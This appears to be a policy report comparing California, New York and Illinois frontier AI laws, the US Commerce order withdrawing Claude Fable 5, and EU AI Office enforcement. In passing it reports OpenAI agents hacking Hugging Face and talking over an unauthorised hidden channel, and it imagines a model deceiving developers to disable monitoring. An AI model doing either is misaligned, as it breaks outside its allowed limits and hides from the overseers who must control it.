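All three states use the same thresholds. The threshold for a frontier developer is 10²⁶ computing operations, as in the FRONTIER Act. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York adopted the revenue test in a March 2026 amendment that also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

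The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. The state may therefore learn about research models that a pre-release review would miss, such as the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

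Under SB 53, each lab decides what to promise in its safety framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. If a framework contained a pause pledge like Anthropic's old one, the state could fine the lab for ignoring it, so labs have a reason to promise less. A lab could also delete the pledge, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

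| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
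| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Fee for large developers | None | A share of the office's costs | A share of the agency's costs |
| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

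### The powers of each office

New York's office has the most power to add requirements for labs. It can write regulations that require labs to report or publish more than the law does, including information after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the first incident reports are too short to be useful, the office can require more detail without new legislation. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only to let labs meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard.

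In New York and Illinois, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles the national registry that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed, but the penalty is weak. A lab that operated for a year without filing would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000, plus its unpaid fees. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also does not let the agency reject a statement because the model is unsafe.

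Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. Each year an outside auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system for pollution audits.

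The auditor can also see more than the state can. Labs must show auditors unredacted documents. They then have 30 days to send the agency and the attorney general a copy of the audit report, from which they may remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security. They must explain each kind of redaction, but an official who doubts the explanation has no clear right under the act to see the full text.

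None of the three states appears to have announced how many people will do this work or how much they will cost. The fees in New York and Illinois should at least provide steady funding. California's SB 53 charges labs nothing and includes no money for reviewing reports, so the Office of Emergency Services has to staff the reviews from its normal budget. The California attorney general's office is building its own expertise through a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing a Reuters interview.

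### Following one incident report

Suppose a lab in San Francisco finds that a model has deceived its developers in order to switch off their monitoring. SB 53 requires a report only if this is a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
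- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The lab's case could fall under the last definition, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke this behaviour. If it does, the lab has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

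The lab files its report through a confidential portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES staff must review the report. After considering trade secrets and security, they may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. From 2027 they must also include the incident in an annual summary that does not name the lab.

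Under SB 53, that is nearly all the office can do. The act does not let it demand the lab's logs, send inspectors or order the lab to stop using the model. The attorney general can sue for a penalty if the lab reported late, made a false statement or broke its own framework. But a lab that did none of these things has not violated SB 53, however serious the incident was.

Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* described the attack as doing no serious damage, so only the definition about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents did communicate through an unauthorised channel, and the company was testing their hacking ability rather than trying to make them deceive it. A lawyer could still argue that using a hidden channel is not deceiving the developer. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public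 may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

The deadline also depends on how well a lab monitors its own models. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a lab with poor monitoring gets more time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed out that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This rule makes it harder for a lab to delay by calling its investigation unfinished, but it does not help if nobody at the lab has noticed anything.

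SB 53 provides two other ways for the state to find out. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The office doesn't have to review reports from the public, though. Employees who work on these risks can go to the attorney general, and the lab may not retaliate against them. Illinois gives employees similar protection, but the RAISE Act doesn't.

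### Penalties compared with revenue

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The largest penalty for a single violation under any of the three laws is $3 million:

$3 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.005%

Anthropic earns about $124,000 a minute at that rate, so it would earn $3 million in 24 minutes. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue. Before the March amendment, New York could have fined a lab up to $30 million for a repeat violation, or roughly four hours of revenue.

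A state can add penalties together if a lab commits several violations, and the fine is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer that barely meets the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 and the Illinois act require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they set no civil penalty for developers below that threshold that fail to report one.

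No large lab would change its plans to avoid a fine of this size. The laws probably have more effect through the written record they create. A lab that lies in its framework or hides an incident creates evidence that could be used by prosecutors, investors and anyone who later sues under another law.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the subpoena also covered other security incidents and risks involving the company. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

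Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It says this created a public nuisance and violated the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims rest on law much older than SB 53, and neither depends on whether the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. A court can also order a company to end a public nuisance, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only money.

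The lawsuit shows that a state can investigate and sue a lab without a special AI law, but that doing so is slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had paused and restarted its frontier training twice. California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53, and it has not published an incident summary. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January.

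Bonta's willingness to sue is some evidence of independence, because California has a lot to lose financially. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A future governor or attorney general might be more reluctant to upset companies that contribute so much to the state's finances.

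### Reaching labs in other states and countries

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs nearby, so California can regulate most of the leading American labs where they are based. New York and Illinois base their authority mainly on the business the labs do in those states. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and Illinois uses the same test for its disclosure statements. California's SB 53 has no explicit limit of this kind, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California.

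A lab cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. Labs could in theory block those users, but they would lose some of their best customers, and most will find it easier to follow the rules everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

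States have used their markets this way before. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. The decision suggests that a state can set conditions for selling a product to its residents, but it does not settle how far California can regulate a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only internally.

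Enforcement abroad is much harder. An Illinois court could fine a Chinese lab whose chatbot people use in Chicago, but if the lab had no property in the United States, the state would probably never collect the money. The state also could not make the lab let an auditor into its offices.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, among other requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted the injunction, Florida would have more direct control over OpenAI's training than any of the three frontier AI laws gives a state.

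### How Washington could displace the laws

Federal preemption is the greatest threat to the state offices, because one act of Congress could end most of their work. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Government Technology reported that states may also lose federal broadband money if they keep laws the administration objects to. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law is invalid, for example because it interferes too much with trade between states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

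Congress could do much more. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft package that the FRONTIER Act came from. For three years, with an option to renew, the draft would have displaced state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena reported that this was the most contested part of the draft, and that Trahan's office expected the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized". If the draft had become law in December 2026, it would have displaced state laws until December 2029, and Illinois would have missed its first two years of audits, though the FRONTIER Act's own audits might have replaced them.

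The draft would have left in place state rules on how people use AI and general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Bonta's claim about unfair business practices would therefore have had a good chance of surviving, but SB 53 would not.

Two House proposals from November 2026 would leave the states with much more power because both would keep stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The other, which Lau and colleagues mention, is an outline from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Under this approach, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline might replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require 24 hours.

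The stronger law is not always obvious. Illinois requires audits of some developers that would fall below the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, but the federal bill would add licensed assessors for the biggest labs. If Congress did not specify whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, labs and states would probably litigate the question for years.

The November elections improved the states' position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained five attorney general offices, including the one in Texas. A broad ban on state laws is now much less likely to pass after January. But Trump could veto a bill that protected those laws, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

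### One national rule or several state laws?

Supporters of a single national rule can point to duplication among the state laws. From January, a lab will have to report the same incident to three state offices under two deadlines. It will also have to renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each new state law could add another definition or form, and reporting an incident may take up the time of the engineers who should be fixing it, as well as the lab's lawyers.

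So far, the burden of complying with all three states' laws looks manageable. The laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. All three also let labs meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least equivalent, though Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication without overriding any state law.

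Expertise is a better argument for a national rule. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and it would be wasteful for three states, let alone fifty, to compete for them. Federal agencies already test models and can see classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. National rules would also be more representative, since people in Ohio have no vote on the California laws that shape the models they use.

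The main argument for state action is that Congress has had years to pass a law and has not done so. Bonta told TheWrap that the president calls the threat a hoax and Congress is unwilling to legislate, and he argued for as many regulators as possible. He also expects state enforcement to encourage federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act already shows some sign of this influence. It defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as SB 53, and its incident deadline matches New York's.

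States can also try different methods while nobody knows which works best. By 2029 Illinois will have had mandatory audits for at least a year, and Congress could compare the results there with those in California and New York. A national ban on state rules would prevent that comparison.

The strongest option is probably a federal minimum that states may exceed. Labs would have one basic set of duties, and the federal government could concentrate scarce experts in one place. If a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, as happened with the 2023 executive order on AI, state attorneys general could still enforce state rules.

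## The US executive branch: the order against Claude Fable 5

None of the three state offices can make a lab withdraw a dangerous model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, in one evening by sending a letter based on export-control law. The model was offline for almost three weeks.

The executive branch could move this fast because Congress had already given it broad powers over trade and national security. LawAI had listed the export control regulations among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI. But Congress had granted these powers mainly with weapons, machines and software in mind, and officials had never used them to control access to an AI model.

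### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. The guardrails matter because Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours helping the company attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a general way around them.

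Within days, officials believed the safeguards could be bypassed. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, without success. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Within hours the company had disabled both models for all customers, but its older models stayed available.

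The letter was confidential, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, House members wrote to Commerce asking for its legal authority, its procedure and the facts behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. He now allowed the company to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline, so Mythos came back first despite having weaker safeguards.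 This makes some sense, because the government knew who would be using Mythos but could not know who would be using Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the final letter, which Reuters saw and DW reported, he said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

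### The power behind the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides when a company needs a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. It normally does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually name particular customers, whereas the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

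Export law can apply to disclosures made within the United States. If a company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the worry about hacking, but it is a strange basis for an order that also barred Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against foreign persons regardless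 of country.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. When somebody in Paris sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes to Paris. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

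The government can argue that access to a model's answers gradually gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Skilled programmers can, with much effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If that possibility does not make a program a controlled release, distillation probably should not make access to a model one either.

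Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he considers the legal framework at least plausible and suggests that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular kinds of answer. The order's legal basis therefore looks fairly strong for employees who handle the weights and weak for ordinary users, the people it mostly affected. Legion LegalTech sued to have the controls struck down, and Lutnick withdrew them a week later.

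### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents in the United States. Anthropic blocked them too, explaining in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded most users abroad, but not foreign students, visiting workers and tourists in the United States, whose connections look the same as everyone else's. Many customers are companies, which may give hundreds of employees access through one account.

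Even a good identity check might not have protected Anthropic. Suppose Fable had 50 million users in the United States and 5% of them were foreign nationals without permanent residence. A check that caught 99% of these people would still miss:

50 million × 0.05 × 0.01 = 25,000 people

Each could have put the company in breach of an order backed by criminal penalties. The figures are invented, but they show why a lab's lawyers would prefer a complete shutdown to an imperfect filter.

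Commerce officials may well have expected this result. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model "locked down" until the government had strengthened its defences, which would take a few weeks. Export law gives the department no obvious power to stop a company from selling a model to Americans, but a nationality rule that the company could not apply had the same effect.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction could keep researchers from working on the problem the government wanted them to fix. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees after two weeks, but he could have done so in the first letter.

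### The arguments over the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail. He said the administration used export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Mayer Brown is doubtful about the law but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The order can also be defended as a precaution, since a company can restore a model after two weeks offline but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

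Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government feared. It said applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". R Street, a free-market think tank, likewise argued that all software has flaws that need patching. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people defending computer networks, including those in allied countries.

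William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, gives some support to both sides in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He considers unregulated access to the technology dangerous, but warns that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment. He also warns that no technical fix is permanent. If he is right about that, the government cannot sensibly require unbreakable safeguards and has to decide how much risk it will accept. Lutnick never published a figure or a test for acceptable risk.

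Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks described a fault that Anthropic should have fixed, the official who spoke to Axios wanted time to strengthen government systems, and Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Each reason implies a different condition for lifting the order, and an outsider cannot tell which one Anthropic had met by 30 June or whether the original danger had gone.

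Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. However, on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, although they did not order OpenAI to limit its release.

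The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies its computing power. Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning somewhat more believable, though it also develops its own models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026).

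A short pause was probably defensible if officials sincerely believed the safeguards were failing, but a worldwide restriction with no published evidence and no stated conditions for lifting it is much harder to defend. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. He wanted the decision to rest on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic got neither.

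### What "voluntary" review means now

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary pre-release access on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. Participating labs can also work with federal officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the process. The Fable order therefore gives the voluntary scheme some of the enforcement it otherwise lacks. The threat of a similar order may work even if its legal basis is weak, because a lab that won in court a year later would still have lost a year of sales.

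OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that other labs noticed the order. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

However, taking part in government testing does not guarantee a lab much. The US government helped test Fable before its launch and still acted against it three days after the launch. A proper clearance process would record which tests a model had passed, and officials would need new evidence to reverse the result. Without such a process, a lab that cooperates gives up information and time but could still receive the same kind of letter.

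### The office that tests and the office that orders

When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, he said this was the responsibility of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

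CAISI tests models under agreements that labs enter voluntarily. It cannot demand a model, order a lab to fix one or prevent a release. BIS has strong legal powers but has spent decades judging chips, machines and software, not the behaviour of language models. The Commerce Department can combine its two offices' strengths only if CAISI overcomes its shortage of money and talent.

Few other people had to agree to the Fable order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter needs no such review and that the Fable letter had none. Skipping the review saved days or weeks, but no other department had to examine CAISI's evidence or consider whether a narrower order would be enough. Liccardo and his colleagues questioned whether skipping it was lawful. The section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited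 also provides for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the name comes from an executive order he had signed five days earlier, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

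The force has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will examine biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would help with a problem present throughout the Fable affair, in which officials seem to have acted on a tip from a company rather than on a regular flow of information.

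The force can recommend this duty but cannot create it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and it has no known power to inspect a lab or stop a model. But some of its members run agencies with such powers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair, and Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. If they agreed on a policy, they could carry it out using existing consumer protection, procurement and export powers.

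Clayton may also favour the SEC-supervised regulator that the White House was considering in July. He used to chair the SEC, and he has cited the SEC's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to managing risk as models for AI.

The force's independence is doubtful. Trump tasked it with keeping the United States ahead in AI as well as studying the dangers, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The force's report must also cover the harm excessive regulation could do. Considering that harm is reasonable, but a body with this mandate will find it awkward to recommend that the leading American lab stop. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, objected that the force has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

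### Evidence from chip controls

BIS has much more experience with AI chips than with AI models. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI training chips to China, and its record shows how well it can enforce a rule when a company does not comply voluntarily.

The Fable order needed almost no enforcement. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, and it switched the models off the same evening. Export controls on chips are harder to enforce, because chips leave the seller's control and a buyer can resell them or hide who is using them. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

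Such a case requires investigators to trace the company's owners, find its servers in several countries and establish who uses them. They also face the legal gap that BIS ignored in June. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, the chips never enter China, and BIS has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. Commerce claimed the power to stop a foreign student from using Fable remotely while the House was still trying to give the department clear power over remote access to controlled technology.

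BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More inspectors would help, but the bureau's recent inaction looks more like a result of its priorities than of a staff shortage. By July 2026 it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008 according to CSIS. Committee chairmen wrote to BIS in October 2025 asking for action on high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment, and Representative Bill Huizenga was still asking in July why it had not acted.

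Trump's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence about independence. The rules had kept this chip out of China because it is useful for AI. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The next month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began judging each application separately. A payment to the government does not make the chip any less useful to a foreign military, though there are respectable arguments for allowing the sales, including Reinsch's point that American companies need foreign revenue to develop their next products.

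The H200 decision and the Fable order make a strange policy together, because in January a Chinese company could apply to buy chips that it might use to train its own model, while in June a Canadian working for an American law firm could not use Fable. The president can loosen one control to help a trade deal and tighten another within hours, and BIS has little ability to resist because its leaders work for him.

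### Criteria, appeals and changes of government

A national executive can impose a decision on an unwilling lab faster than any court or legislature. Other labs learn much less from the decision if they don't know what triggered it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States needs a standard way to evaluate models and remedies that match the size of the problem. For example, an official might first require closer monitoring or restrict one risky function, and order a full withdrawal only if that failed.

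Commerce could publish some criteria without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create a temporary category in its control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. A lab could then test its model against the thresholds before launch. Thresholds based on computing power alone would miss a smaller model with the same hacking ability as a larger one.

A lab that disagrees with an order has few ways to appeal it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A lab can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion LegalTech did, but it cannot easily challenge the strength of the evidence in court. Anthropic therefore had good reason to negotiate instead of suing, and its agreement with Lutnick left the legal questions open for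 other labs.

Export controls on AI also change with the administration. The Biden administration issued a rule in its last days, in January 2025, that would have controlled exports of model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, calling it a burden on American innovation, but just over a year later it used export law against a model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. A foreign hospital or bank that suddenly loses access to an American model has a reason to look for one that Washington cannot cut off, and a Chinese lab may be able to supply it.

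Congress would have to create any permanent authority. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency suspension, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval. Requiring approval would delay a suspension, but courts can hear urgent requests within about a day, and the Commerce Department spent longer than that negotiating each of its later letters about Fable.

The Remote Access Security Act is the proposal most relevant to the events of June, since it would give BIS clear authority over foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. On its own, it would do little about the order's other faults. A lab that received a similar letter would have a weaker case in court and might know no more than Anthropic did about what it had to fix.

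## The EU AI Office, with the UK and China for comparison

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover Claude Fable 5, but the European Union has a law written for such models, the AI Act, and an office to enforce it. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models, order them to fix problems and fine them. By early December it had sent more than 30 information requests but had not announced a model evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

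Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more technical staff than the AI Office but cannot compel a lab to do anything. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but it mainly screens chatbots for forbidden content.

### What labs owe under the AI Act

The AI Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models. One set, in Article 53, applies to nearly all of these models. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

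Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The EU therefore has something close to the model registry that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed for the United States.

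Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the systemic risks. A stop rule would address much the same dangers, but the Act sets no limit on how much risk a lab may accept.

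A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Act's legal duties bind all labs, whether or not they follow the code. Labs that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other labs must show compliance another way.

The safety chapter comes close to the stop rule. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. But each lab sets its own criteria and judges its own models, so it has the same conflict of interest that Anthropic had under its old pledge.

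Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. No Chinese lab was on the first list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. (More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code, which deals with labelling AI-generated content.)

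### From a question to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a lab released a model without properly testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Article 91, the Office can request the lab's test results and risk assessment. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn the lab of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq.

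If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's normal interface or deeper technical access, including to source code.

Before August, the Commission could only ask AI companies for access to their models. In May OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic about Mythos were less advanced after four or five meetings, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *European Commission in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic about access to AI models*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. The Commission has not announced that it has used Article 92 on Mythos or any other model.

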